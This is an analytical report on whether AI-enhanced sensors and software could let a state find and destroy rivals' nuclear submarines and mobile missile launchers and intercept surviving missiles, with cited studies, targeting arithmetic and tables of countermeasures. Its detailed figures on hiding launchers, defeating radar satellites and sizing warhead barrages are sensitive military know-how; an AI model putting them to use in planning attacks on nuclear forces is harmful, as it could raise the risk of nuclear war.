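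China's patrol areas are about as large as Russia's, but they include some very shallow water. The Yellow Sea is only 140 metres deep at its deepest, while a typical ballistic missile submarine is close to 170 metres long. A submarine there has to stay near the surface, where its wake is easier to detect, though shallow water also makes passive sonar unreliable. Estimates differ on how noisy Chinese submarines are. In 2009 US naval intelligence considered them easier to detect than Russian Akula-class attack submarines, but a retired American intelligence officer told Congress in 2018 that the US Navy could not be very sure of finding them once a crisis began.

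To reach the open Pacific, Chinese submarines have to pass through straits that the United States and Japan monitor. The Miyako Strait, for example, is about 250 kilometres wide. A line of 13 sensors, each with a detection radius of 10 kilometres, could span it, compared with the 95,000 needed to cover an ocean. Stefanick cites a Chinese naval study which estimated that a large American seabed array near the strait could detect a slow submarine at a range of between 5 and 63 kilometres. Better software could plausibly make such a line much more reliable. But China's longer-range JL-3 missile reduces its submarines' need to pass through the straits.

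Britain's submarines also have the protection of the open Atlantic, but an attacker would usually have to find only one.

### Decoys, jamming and defended waters

Submarines can also use decoys to make the search harder. The simplest decoy plays a recording of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker. In shallow seas, the high frequencies that might expose the fake fade with distance, so a distant sensor might not pick up enough information for even a very good AI to tell the difference. Russia's Rubin design bureau has presented a large drone called Surrogat, with a stated range of 1,400 kilometres, designed to imitate a submarine and lay a false trail. It is not clear whether Surrogat works or is in service.

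Decoys can be useful even if they fool a hunter only briefly. If a hunter meets one false contact for every 10 hours of searching and spends five hours investigating it, a search that would have taken 180 days takes 270. AI that recognised decoys in minutes would save most of the extra 90 days, but only if the hunter could get close enough to hear the difference between a decoy and a submarine.

Jamming adds noise instead of false targets. *The US submarine force should be silent no more* (Clark, 2023) argues that American submarines should generate noise and hide in the resulting confusion, because silence will no longer be enough. This raises *NL* in the sonar equation. Under the simple spreading rule, 20 decibels of extra noise at a sensor would cut its range to a tenth. Defenders can also jam radar satellites or feed them false echoes, although convincing echoes require knowing the satellite's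 position very accurately.

A bastion lets the defender hunt the hunter. Its sensors can be on the seabed, with cables to shore, and its ships and aircraft can use active sonar freely. Stefanick describes the contest as two random searches running at once. Suppose a hunter would take 60 days on average to find its target, and the defender's sensors would take 20 days on average to find the hunter. The chance that the defender succeeds first is

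(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/60) = 75 per cent.

If the hunter gets behind its target unnoticed, the target submarine can lead it within range of a friendly sensor. Navies call this "delousing". China and Russia also have large stocks of mines for use near their ports.

Stefanick argues more broadly that any advance in sensors, drones or AI will help the defender of a bastion before it helps an intruder. The defender can train its software on years of sound collected from the same waters and recharge its drones at docking stations. The argument is persuasive for waters the defender controls, but protecting them ties up ships, aircraft and attack submarines that the defender may need elsewhere. If those forces lost control of the air and the surface in a long war, the attacker could bring in aircraft and ships to search an area far smaller than an ocean. Russia and China would then probably be worse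 off than the United States, whose submarines rely on distance instead of escorts.

### The dispute over transparent oceans

*AI below the waterline* (2026), a Brookings report by Bruce Jones and David Victor, agrees with Sanchez and Stefanick. It accepts that AI is transforming warfare on and above the surface, but concludes that physics keeps the seas "far from transparent" for now. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Jones and Victor think physics sharply limits underwater "kill webs", networks that connect many sensors and weapons. They therefore expect stealth to matter more than connectivity. The report and Stefanick's article are not wholly independent, since he is a fellow at Brookings and thanks Jones for ideas.

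A 2020 study from the Australian National University reached the opposite conclusion. It predicted that future technologies would make the oceans broadly transparent, and that ways of avoiding detection would matter less in the coming decades than they had in the past. Much of the disagreement is about the second prediction, because Stefanick expects decoys, jamming and defended waters to improve faster than the means of tracking submarines. The Australian study looked further ahead and considered technology in general, which makes its conclusion harder to refute but less useful for identifying which sensor would make submarines trackable.

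David Stupples, writing for City St George's, University of London, expects the oceans to become transparent as early as the 2030s. He imagines ships, aircraft and surface drones sharing data to fix submarines' positions in real time, with satellites flagging anomalies and fibre-optic cables on the seabed picking up sound. He compares this to the way radar exposed aircraft in the twentieth century, but no signal travels through seawater as easily as radio waves travel through air. The comparison is more convincing near coasts, where he places swarms of underwater drones and where cables and ships are common.

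China is trying to build something similar. At a March 2026 hearing of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, the opening remarks described heavy Chinese investment in submarines, underwater drones, seabed sensors and ocean mapping. Graham and Singer's *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* describes a five-layer sensor network, stretching from the seabed to space, under a strategy called Transparent Ocean. Chinese and Russian forces shared tracking data in real time during exercises near Vladivostok in August 2025.

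Horowitz (2026), who gave evidence to the same commission, thinks China could easily take the lead in putting new undersea technology into service over the next 10 to 15 years, because it has fewer industrial constraints than the United States and is more willing to deploy imperfect systems. He thinks the challenge is greatest in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait, but cautions that public information about the Chinese programme is limited.

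Some Chinese articles make the stronger claim that such a system could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5 per cent. Asia Times contrasts this with the view of Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, that the system would need several layers of connected sensors and probably a great deal of data on how each target sounds. Even if the claim were true, there would be a 40 per cent chance that at least one of ten American submarines at sea survived, assuming their fates were independent.

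The location of China's sensors matters more than their number. In 2017 Chinese state media announced a plan to spend about $300 million over five years on a surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. American attack submarines operate there, but American ballistic missile submarines don't need to. China is much weaker at hunting submarines beyond the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. For now, its network mainly protects its own submarines and makes American operations near its coast more dangerous.

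Clark agrees that seabed arrays are spreading but does not think new sonar alone will make the oceans transparent. Fixed networks can also be attacked. Peck (2025) reports in *China's military wants to target US undersea sensor network* that Chinese experts believe the American network has several vulnerabilities, and a Chinese network would presumably have similar ones. A Norwegian undersea surveillance system had its cables cut in 2021, and nobody has publicly established who was responsible.

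Sanchez thinks a threat to ballistic missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. His survey is strong evidence against the technologies people have proposed so far, but weaker evidence against methods that a much more capable AI might discover. Stefanick urges the United States to keep studying ocean physics in case some new combination of effects and sensors makes tracking possible. He expects that using such a discovery across a whole ocean would require a system too large to hide.

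Better software for existing sensors would not require such a system. It would help most where those sensors are dense, such as around China's exits to the Pacific and along the routes Russian submarines take into the Norwegian Sea. No rival is known to have a comparable network across the open Atlantic and Pacific, so a rival using the same software would have much less data for finding American submarines.

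## Can AI find mobile missile launchers in time to strike them?

A truck on a road is easier to detect than a submarine in the ocean, because light and radar travel well through air. Pimpale considers finding mobile launchers the most technically achievable part of a disarming strike. He thinks a state could already build satellites that track trucks continuously across a whole country, without a lead in AI. But a launcher can drive away after a satellite detects it and before a warhead arrives, and it can hide before the next satellite passes.

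Russia, China and North Korea keep missiles on mobile launchers. The United States, Britain and France do not, so a state attacking one of them would not have to find mobile launchers.

### From a sighting to a strike

Before an attacker can strike a launcher, a sensor has to record it, and an analyst or a computer has to recognise it as a launcher rather than a fuel tanker. A commander then has to decide to fire, and the weapon has to fly to the target. The launcher can keep driving throughout, so the attacker's success depends mainly on how old the last sighting is when the warhead lands.

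A launcher that drives at speed *v* for time *t* in an unknown direction is somewhere in a circle of area

*A* = π(*vt*)².

A launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can be up to 30 kilometres away half an hour after it is last seen, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. After ten minutes it can be at most 10 kilometres away, and the circle covers about 314 square kilometres, so cutting the delay to a third cuts the search area to a ninth.

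Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, worked out how many warheads such an area would require. Li, a Chinese arms control scholar, assumed that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a typical launcher within 2.875 kilometres. If the launcher stays on roads, the attacker has to cover only the roads inside the circle, which takes about

*n* = *ρ*π*R*² / 2*r*

warheads. *R* is the radius of the circle, *r* is the distance at which a warhead destroys the launcher, and *ρ* is the length of road per square kilometre, which Li put at 0.17 kilometres for China as a whole. Where roads are very dense, the attacker has to cover the entire circle, which takes about π*R*²/2*r*² warheads. The table applies this method to a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour, and adds the case of a launcher that has only one road to follow.

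| Age of the sighting at impact | Area of the circle (square km) | Warheads, one road only | Warheads, average Chinese roads | Warheads, whole circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 314 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| 20 minutes | 1,257 | 7 | 37 | 76 |
| 30 minutes | 2,827 | 10 | 84 | 171 |
| 60 minutes | 11,310 | 21 | 334 | 684 |

Terrain greatly affects how many warheads an attacker needs to cover everywhere a launcher could have gone. In a mountain valley with one road, the number grows in proportion to the delay instead of its square. Winding roads also reduce the number. If a launcher has to drive 1.4 kilometres for every kilometre it gets from where the satellite saw it, the circle it could have reached has about half the area it would have if the roads were straight.

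When a weapon arrives, the sighting used to aim it is at least as old as the weapon's flight time. Li assumed a flight time of 14 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour can leave a single warhead's lethal radius in under three minutes. Pimpale considers an attacker that would fire from closer range or from orbit and hit inland targets in less than ten minutes. Most of this delay would not matter if the weapon could receive new coordinates in flight and the satellites kept the launcher in view until impact.

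Li considered a case in which the United States knew the positions of 20 Chinese launchers when it fired. If the launchers were moving at 20 kilometres an hour, the limit on China's roughest standard roads, two to four warheads would be enough for each. At 40 kilometres an hour, each would take eight to 16. He concluded that the United States could easily spare that many, so mobility alone would not save the missiles. But China now has about 130 truck launchers for intercontinental missiles. At 40 kilometres an hour, destroying them all would take between 1,040 and 2,080 warheads, and the United States has about 970 deployed on submarines. By Li's method, China's larger force gives it some protection even against an attacker that can see every launcher.

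### What AI adds

Image recognition is the most obvious use of AI for finding mobile launchers, but it depends on how detailed the image is. Fetter and Sankaran describe two groups of satellites run by the American company Planet. More than 150 small Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day at a resolution of four metres. Li estimates that the truck for China's DF-31 missile is 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, so in a Dove image it would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide. No software could reliably distinguish the truck from another large lorry at that resolution. Planet's SkySat satellites have a resolution of half a metre, which makes the same truck 36 pixels long and five wide.

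AI can also combine different kinds of evidence. In *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles*, a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Bracken (2020) expects the breakthrough in finding launchers to come from many sensors observing the same target repeatedly, rather than from any single sensor. These sources include satellites, drones, phone tracking, security cameras and hacked computers. AI would direct the sensors, identify the target and pass its position to a weapon. Bracken compares this to Uber, which combined existing maps, phones and payment systems into something new. He expects fast progress because much of the technology comes from commercial companies.

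If radar finds a launcher 60 per cent of the time and other sources independently find it 50 per cent of the time, at least one finds it 80 per cent of the time. But a launcher in a tunnel, with the crew's phones switched off, could escape all of them at once.

A third use of AI is to predict launchers' movements. Li estimates that the DF-31 truck weighs about 56 tonnes with its missile, so it cannot use some bridges and tracks, and crews may have habits that software could learn. If AI could identify with 90 per cent confidence which tenth of the circle a launcher was in, the attacker would need only a tenth as many warheads, but should expect two out of 20 launchers to survive. Crews could defeat the prediction by choosing routes at random.

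AI could also save time. Suppose it takes ten minutes to download and analyse an image, five minutes to decide and 14 minutes for the missile to arrive. The sighting is then 29 minutes old at impact, and a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,640 square kilometres. Software that cut the ten minutes to one would more than halve that area. The time saved could matter most when a surviving launcher stopped to fire. Li cites a report of a Chinese exercise in which the crew began preparing at 9:58 and launched at 10:25. With a 14-minute flight, an attacker would have had 13 minutes to notice the launcher and fire at it. A human analyst might well miss that deadline, though crews may be faster now.

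None of this helps when no satellite is overhead. In 2024 the 21 SkySats could photograph a given place about six times a day on average, and Planet planned to increase this to as many as 30. Thirty evenly spaced visits would still leave gaps of 48 minutes, and ordinary cameras do not work at night or through cloud.

### How many radar satellites it takes

The case for tracking launchers from space depends on radar, because it works in the dark and through cloud. A satellite can use synthetic aperture radar, which combines the echoes collected along its path into a detailed picture and works best on stationary objects. It can also use moving-target radar, which detects the slight change in frequency in an echo from something approaching or receding. This mode can pick a moving truck out of a large area but loses it when it stops, so the satellite then has to take a still picture to check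 whether the truck is there.

Lieber and Press used North Korea to show what radar satellites could cover. A sample research proposal in the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton 2021 Nuclear Security Grant Program* (2021) says that the 21-satellite constellation they analysed has significant gaps in coverage, and that they underestimated what a defender could do with those gaps. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so a launcher crew can hide while one is overhead and drive tens of kilometres before the next arrives. The attacker then loses track of the launcher for as long as it can stay hidden.

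The uncertainty also grows with each gap. With half-hour gaps, a launcher travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be up to 30 kilometres away after one gap and 120 kilometres away after four. It could then be anywhere in a circle of about 45,000 square kilometres, slightly larger than Denmark. The attacker's best response is probably to list every building, tunnel and wood where an 18-metre truck could hide. If there were 30 such places within the launcher's reach, watching or destroying them all would be much easier than covering the whole circle.

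North Korea is a favourable case for the attacker because it has few roads and a small arsenal, but the country's small size does not much reduce the number of satellites needed to watch it continuously. A satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over other parts of the world, so continuous coverage of even a small country takes a constellation that could watch most of the globe.

Li's model also has 21 satellites, which orbit at 1,000 kilometres and can detect an ordinary launcher 2,800 kilometres away. Each can watch a given spot for about 13 minutes before another takes over, so a launcher that drives for two hours a day would go through about nine handovers. If the software picks out the right truck at 99 per cent of handovers, it has a 91 per cent chance of following one launcher through the day, but only a 16 per cent chance of following all 20. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, the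 chance of following all 20 would rise to 84 per cent, so better AI could help a lot at this step. But an attacker waiting for the right moment might have to keep all the launchers in view for weeks, and would have to find again any that it lost.

For his 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, Thomas MacDonald designed a set of satellite constellations and ran repeated simulations with random variation to see how often they would detect mobile missile launchers. He then modelled the attacker's growing uncertainty about each launcher's location and covered the possible locations with warheads. He modelled attacks on a rival of similar strength and on a weaker one. In his model, tracking took 50 or more satellites, depending on the conditions, and the whole system cost on the order of a few hundred billion dollars.

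Launch costs are a tiny part of MacDonald's total. According to Fetter and Sankaran, putting a kilogram into low orbit cost about $65,000 on the Space Shuttle and costs about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. At the lower price, launching 50 radar satellites of two tonnes each would cost about $150 million. Any large saving would therefore have to come from the satellites and the systems that support them. Pimpale expects AI to provide such savings, and a tenfold reduction would bring the total down to tens of billions of dollars. A superpower that badly wanted the system could perhaps afford it at either price. MacDonald's doubts rest mainly on the number of countermeasures that are cheap or already available.

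### The constellations so far

The United States has long wanted to find mobile missile launchers in time to strike them. In 1998 it began a programme called Discoverer II, which was to lead to 24 radar satellites at about $100 million each. Congress ended it in 2000 because the costs and schedule were uncertain. The Congressional Budget Office linked its successor, Space Radar, to a 2006 Pentagon review that called for persistent tracking of moving targets in places American aircraft could not enter. The first operational satellite was at one point due in 2015, but the United States never built the constellation.

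The United States currently plans to replace the E-8 JSTARS, a radar aircraft, with satellites that detect moving targets, with the first launches in 2028. Pimpale says that persistent coverage is a goal but that the number of satellites and their resolution are classified. The aircraft could distinguish tanks from trucks, and he expects the satellites to do the same. He thinks China is working towards a similar capability on a similar schedule, though it has released fewer details. Fetter and Sankaran say China launched more than 400 satellites in about two years as part of an effort to improve its military surveillance and targeting.

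Pimpale estimates that a radar satellite currently passes over a given region about once every 30 minutes. Commercial radar satellites can already image moving trucks. As of 2026, then, sensors can detect a launcher in the open, but the gaps between passes are long enough for a careful crew to avoid detection. If the American constellation works as planned, crews will no longer be able to rely on those gaps and will need another way to hide.

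### Hiding from continuous coverage

Li examined how a launcher could hide from his 21 satellites even while one was overhead. The simplest method is to drive close beside something tall. If a launcher drives three metres from a row of ten-metre buildings, the buildings block the radar unless the satellite is more than 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, the satellite is too close to directly overhead for its radar to detect moving targets. Li put the chance of detection at less than one in four. A steep hillside gave about the same protection, and a road lined with trees hid the launcher almost completely.

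More satellites would help, because one of them might have a better angle. If each had a 24 per cent chance of detecting the launcher and the chances were independent, four satellites would have a 67 per cent chance of detecting it at least once. But the attacker would have to pay for four times as many satellites.

A launcher also disappears from moving-target radar when it drives at nearly a right angle to the beam, because it is then barely approaching or receding. At 20 kilometres an hour on a straight road, this lasts between 36 and 100 seconds, and the launcher covers a few hundred metres. The radar will find it again on an empty road, but at a busy junction it may not be able to distinguish the launcher from other vehicles. AI might recognise the launcher from its size, speed and earlier behaviour if the radar recorded enough detail.

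Li's third method is to cover the truck with a flat-sided cabinet that reflects radar away from the satellite. An ordinary launcher reflects as much radar as a target of about ten square metres. Reducing that to two square metres would raise the number of satellites needed from 21 to 50, and reducing it to 0.2 would raise the number to 200. At the theoretical limit of 0.01, the attacker would need more than 2,100, which Li thought would make the system too expensive. That is less certain today, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 working Starlink satellites in April 2024. However, Fetter and Sankaran put the cost of a Starlink satellite at only about $250,000, and a powerful radar satellite costs far more. The 0.01 limit is also optimistic for the defender, because the driver has to see out of the front.

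Pimpale analyzes this contest further, drawing partly on MacDonald's 2025 article "Tracking mobile missiles". The table lists the main countermeasures Pimpale discusses, how the attacker might respond, and what could still go wrong for the attacker.

| Countermeasure | The attacker's response | Remaining problem for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Moving only between satellite passes | More satellites, or dummy ones that make crews hide more often | It needs nearly continuous coverage |
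| Patrolling in mountains | Radar from several angles, and cameras looking straight down | Deep valleys block radar, and cameras need clear daylight |
| Covering roads with metal mesh, which blocks radar | Cameras that see through the mesh | The defender can add opaque cloth |
| Covering roads with mesh and cloth | Satellite lasers that detect engine exhaust | Crews can switch engines off, and the defender can seal the tunnels or use electric trucks |
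| Jamming the radar | Locating the jammers from their own signals | The defender can add decoy jammers |
| Decoy launchers | Attacking every possible launcher | It may run out of weapons |

Hidden ground sensors could detect a launcher even inside a sealed tunnel, but someone would have to plant them, and discovering one would probably lead to a search for the rest. Hacked dashboard cameras might occasionally record a launcher on a public road. Drones could get closer, but most are slow, and Russia and China could shoot many of them down.

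The most effective of these countermeasures is probably a covered road, and Pimpale thinks a government could build a few hundred miles of it on its own remote land within weeks or months. But he also points out that a missile force relying on a fixed network of tunnels has lost much of what made it hard to attack. By Li's figures, a 100-kiloton warhead covers 5.75 kilometres of road, so about 87 warheads could cover 500 kilometres of tunnel without the attacker knowing where in it any launcher was. To absorb all 970 warheads deployed on American submarines, the network would have to be about 5,600 kilometres long, assuming that the tunnels gave no protection against the blast. Pimpale compares such a network to the expensive shelter schemes that the United States considered for its MX missile and abandoned in the 1980s.

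A few covered stretches spread among thousands of kilometres of ordinary roads, together with decoys and tree cover, would leave the attacker unsure where to look without confining the launchers to one network. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier studies underestimated survivability because they assumed crews would operate their launchers badly. In his analysis, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to protect the missiles today, and technical countermeasures, some already in use, could protect them into the near future. He did not say what would happen against an opponent with a very large lead in AI.

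If a country builds a satellite constellation openly, the defender has time to respond, because nets and decoys take months to deploy while the constellation takes years and other countries can watch the launches. Pimpale therefore sees particular value in acquiring the ability to track launchers secretly, perhaps by adding radar to satellites that appear to be for communications. The defender would then have no reason to cover its roads until it was too late. Pimpale admits that it might be impossible to keep the project secret.

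A defender could also attack the satellites. Radar is the only kind of satellite sensor that can watch large areas at night and through cloud, so losing it would reopen the gaps the constellation was meant to close. Losing a few satellites matters less when a constellation has large numbers of small ones. This makes it less obvious that the attacker has overwhelming advantages in space, which Burdette (2025) describes as the conventional wisdom in a study of how well American constellations would withstand Chinese attacks. But a defender trying to hide launchers might need only a temporary gap over the right region, which jamming could create without destroying anything.

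### Launchers in garrison

In the peacetime surprise attack that Pimpale describes, Russia's and China's mobile launchers are still in their garrisons, where the attacker could destroy them as it would silos, without needing AI to find them. He expects tracking to matter only if the defender has already gone on alert or has started keeping launchers on constant patrol.

CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, a commentary on the attacks on Iranian and Russian forces in June 2025, estimates how much dispersal would help China's launchers survive. It uses a 2020 model by the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang, in which China moves its launchers to underground sites in a crisis and American sensors have several chances to detect them. If China keeps its current peacetime practices, very few of the launchers survive. If China is on high alert in the 2030s, with a considerably larger force than it has today, up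 to 22 launchers survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads. This assumes that American surveillance keeps improving and that China remains cautious about how reliable its warheads are.

Thirty warheads of 425 kilotons each could devastate American cities. The commentary also casts doubt on whether the United States could carry out the attack. If it held half its deployed weapons in reserve against Russia, it would have too few nuclear warheads left for China and would also need cruise missiles. These might already be in short supply during a war, and they could not reach silo fields deep inside China. The United States would also need control of the air before its aircraft could wait overhead for a launcher to appear.

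CSIS considers Israel's attack on Iran a closer guide to an attack on nuclear forces than the better-known American hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Israel had years to prepare, and it had infiltrated Iran's military and smuggled in drones. It claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and to have prevented a planned barrage of 1,000 missiles. The first two waves of Iranian retaliation involved 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves only tens. The operation was a considerable success at limiting damage from conventional missiles. But by Israel's own count about 240 launchers survived, and if those had carried nuclear weapons, the operation would have been a catastrophe for Israel.

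### What an imperfect hunt does to a crisis

Because launchers are much safer on the road than in garrison, their owner has a strong reason to send them out early in a crisis. A rival may see this as preparation for an attack. The rival also knows that its best chance of destroying the launchers is disappearing, and may be tempted to strike before they leave. This can happen even if neither side can reliably track dispersed launchers, as long as both know that launchers are much easier to find at their bases.

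Bracken calls the full dispersal of mobile missile launchers an "extraordinary, dangerous threshold" and wrote in 2020 that no country had ever crossed it. A state can disperse its launchers partly to raise the danger of war, which shows a rival that it is willing to take risks. American nuclear alerts in the Cold War had a similar purpose. In 1962, however, the United States did not know where the Soviet missiles in Europe were. In a future crisis, a major power might be able to locate its opponent's missiles precisely and attack them with conventional weapons, which would make an alert much more dangerous for the side that ordered it. Bracken worries especially about Pakistan and North Korea. He thinks they have been slow to realise how well others might track their launchers, and that dispersing all of them could turn a confrontation into a nuclear war.

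Bracken also argues that rivals will compete in this field whether or not the hunt works well enough for a disarming strike. They want to find missiles, but they also use the hunt to learn how to put AI into their armed forces, and none wants to fall behind. Outsiders would find it hard to judge who was ahead. During the Cold War, satellites could count missiles, with difficulty, but a photograph of a data centre doesn't show the algorithms running inside it. Bracken compares this competition to the 1980s, when several American technologies together created a theoretical ability to strike first, and the Soviet Union responded with paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices.

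His report is stronger on how governments might behave than on whether tracking would work. He largely infers rapid progress from the available technologies and, unlike Li and MacDonald, does not weigh them against netting or tree cover. But his argument about crises holds even if Li and MacDonald are right about the technology, because leaders act on what they believe a rival can see.

Li reached a similar conclusion from the Chinese side. He feared that the United States would claim it could track China's missiles when it could not. American leaders who believed the claim might take more risks in a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese leaders who believed it might stop storing warheads separately and put them on launchers moving along public roads, where accidents and theft are more likely.

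## Can missile defence and attacks on command systems stop what survives?

In the CSIS estimate most favourable to China, 22 truck launchers survive an American attack, carrying fewer than 30 working warheads between them. The attacker can still try to shoot down missiles fired by those launchers, or by a single submarine it missed, or try to stop the order to fire from reaching the crews. Pimpale thinks missile defence is what makes a disarming strike viable, because he expects even a well-executed strike to miss something.

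The United States has 44 interceptors to defend its territory against long-range missiles, 40 in Alaska and four in California. According to the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), they destroyed their targets in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. Operators would fire four or five at each object that might be a warhead, so 44 are enough for at most 11 objects. If each interceptor has a 55 per cent chance of success and failures are independent, firing four at each of 11 warheads gives a 63 per cent chance of stopping them all. The other 19 of China's 30 warheads would meet no defence. The United States would need 210 interceptors, seven per warhead, for about a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 30.

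Those figures overstate how well the system would work, because the tests were scripted and the calculation leaves out decoys. But an attacker that strikes first has an advantage over an ordinary defender, since it knows roughly when retaliation will come and can have every radar and ship ready.

### Decoys and the middle of the flight

A long-range missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, its engines burn for three to five minutes. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere for about a minute.

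The 44 interceptors work in midcourse, the phase that gives the defence the most time. But space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. The missile can release balloons that look like warheads, or hide the warhead inside one balloon among many. If each of the 30 warheads travelled with nine convincing decoys, firing seven interceptors at every object would take 2,100 interceptors. At about $70 million each, the price of the current model, they would cost $147 billion. That is far more than the decoys would cost, and the cost-exchange ratio is worse for the defence in midcourse than in any other phase.

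Extra interceptors also don't help if they all fail for the same reason, such as a design flaw or an inability to pick out the warhead. And a rival can explode a nuclear weapon high above the atmosphere, creating a cloud of ionised gas hundreds of kilometres across that stops some radars from tracking objects behind it. The American Physical Society concludes that such explosions could defeat any current or planned midcourse defence.

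AI might help missile defences distinguish warheads from decoys, since few decoys are perfect. Software that combined radar and infrared data might detect that one object cools or wobbles differently from the others. However, the interceptor's own sensor detects only points of light until a few seconds before impact, and training data is scarce. There have been 20 interception tests in 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each, and as of 2021 none had included complex countermeasures. Russia and China have worked on their countermeasures for decades, and an AI trained on simulated decoys might not be tested against the real ones until a retaliatory strike.

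In the terminal phase, the atmosphere strips away light decoys, but only in about the last ten seconds. Interceptors have to be close to the target, so each site protects one metropolitan area or military base. An attacker would need a site near every city it was unwilling to lose.

Recent combat gives some idea of how well missile defences work against missiles without decoys. In April 2024 Iran launched about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel after giving advance warning. Roughly half failed on their own, and Israel and its allies intercepted an estimated 60 to 80 per cent of the rest. Against 30 nuclear warheads, a defence that stopped 80 per cent would let six through. Long-range warheads also travel more than twice as fast as those Iranian missiles.

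### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting a missile during its boost phase, before it releases its warheads and decoys, avoids the decoy problem and destroys all its warheads at once. An American submarine carries 80 to 100 warheads on 20 missiles, so an attacker that could hit the missiles this early would have 20 targets instead of 80 to 100.

Interceptors would struggle to reach a missile in time. An interceptor travelling at five kilometres a second covers 500 kilometres in 100 seconds, so one launched from land, sea or air would usually have to start within about 500 kilometres of the interception point. China's silo fields are deep inland, and a submarine can fire from waters the attacker does not control, so only interceptors already overhead could reach missiles launched from both.

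But a satellite in low orbit cannot stay overhead. It circles the earth while the earth turns beneath it, so at any moment nearly all the interceptors are somewhere else. Engineers call this the absentee problem. If the interceptors are spread evenly around the globe, the share within reach of a launch is roughly

(*R* / 2*r*)²,

where *R* is how far an interceptor can travel in time and *r* is the radius of its orbit, about 6,800 kilometres. With a reach of 600 kilometres, about one interceptor in 500 is close enough. If the missile's engines burn out sooner and the reach falls to 300 kilometres, it is one in about 2,000. This is why solid-fuel missiles, which burn for about three minutes instead of four or five, are so much harder to stop.

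Published estimates of how many orbiting interceptors are needed vary widely, mostly because they assume different attacks. In *Golden Dome*, Lamb and Grego (2025) draw on the American Physical Society study they helped to lead. They report that stopping four liquid-fuel missiles from North Korea would take at least 1,600 interceptors, if these fired automatically and the missiles were heading for the southern or central United States. Stopping ten solid-fuel missiles and protecting all of the continental United States would take about 40,000. The Congressional Budget Office put the number for ten missiles at 7,800, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Scoles, in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, cites an estimate by Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute that about 1,900 would keep an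 average of two within reach of any point on earth.

The number of interceptors within reach grows in proportion to the size of the constellation, so these estimates also imply how many missiles Pimpale's projected 100,000 interceptors could engage if a rival launched the missiles together from one area.

| Estimate | Attack assumed | Interceptors in orbit | Interceptors per missile | Missiles that 100,000 could engage |
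|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb and Grego | 4 liquid-fuel missiles | 1,600 | 400 | 250 |
| Congressional Budget Office | 10 missiles | 7,800 | 780 | 128 |
| Harrison | 1 missile, from anywhere | 1,900 | 1,900 | 53 |
| Lamb and Grego | 10 solid-fuel missiles | 40,000 | 4,000 | 25 |

American submarines carry solid-fuel missiles, so the last row is probably the best guide to a Chinese attack on the United States. By that estimate, 100,000 interceptors would be barely enough to engage one submarine's 20 missiles. A second submarine firing from another ocean would face different interceptors, so the limit applies to each launch area separately.

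The estimates differ most for silo missiles. If China launched its roughly 100 loaded silo missiles on warning, Pimpale's constellation could engage all of them by the Congressional Budget Office's ratio, but only a quarter by Lamb and Grego's less favourable ratio. It could not engage all of America's 400 silo missiles under any of the estimates, unless they were launched in small groups. A constellation of this size could plausibly stop the missiles left after a first strike had destroyed most of a force, but it could not replace the first strike.

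Such a constellation would also be much larger than any yet in orbit. SpaceX has launched about 10,000 Starlink communications satellites in total. Air resistance drags satellites down from the low orbits that interceptors need, so each lasts about five years, and maintaining 100,000 would require launching 20,000 a year.

The Congressional Budget Office expects each interceptor satellite to cost $22 million, so 100,000 would cost $2.2 trillion, plus $440 billion a year for replacements. If AI cut these costs by 90 per cent, the constellation would cost $220 billion, plus $44 billion a year, which a superpower could probably afford. Cheaper rockets would contribute little to that saving, because launches account for less than 5 per cent of the estimated cost at the assumed price of $500 per kilogram, which is already below today's typical price. Mass production would also save less than the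 small companies in Pimpale's cost comparison suggest, because the $22 million is already an average over roughly 30,000 satellites built in 20 years.

A rival could shoot down some of the interceptors before firing its missiles. Forecast International's *Orbits, Budgets, and Absenteeism* (2026) adds that the debris might start a chain of collisions. The attacker's first strike would therefore have to destroy the rival's anti-satellite weapons as well as its nuclear ones.

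Boost-phase interceptors have to fire so quickly that nobody has time to check whether a launch is a missile or a harmless space rocket. A government in peacetime might hesitate to automate that decision. One that had just attacked would avoid this difficulty, because it could treat every launch from its rival's territory as retaliation.

### Golden Dome in late 2026

The United States is already trying to build interceptors of this kind. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for a defence against missile attacks by any adversary, including Russia and China. The programme is now called Golden Dome, and its first goal is more modest. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, gave the first public details in September 2026. The first stage will connect existing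 systems to protect against an attack by a "rogue nation" or a surprise attack on US leaders. The second stage will add newer technology, including directed-energy weapons such as lasers, by 2035.

The first stage would do little to stop Russian or Chinese retaliation. It would do more to protect America's second strike by making it harder for an enemy to kill the people who could order it.

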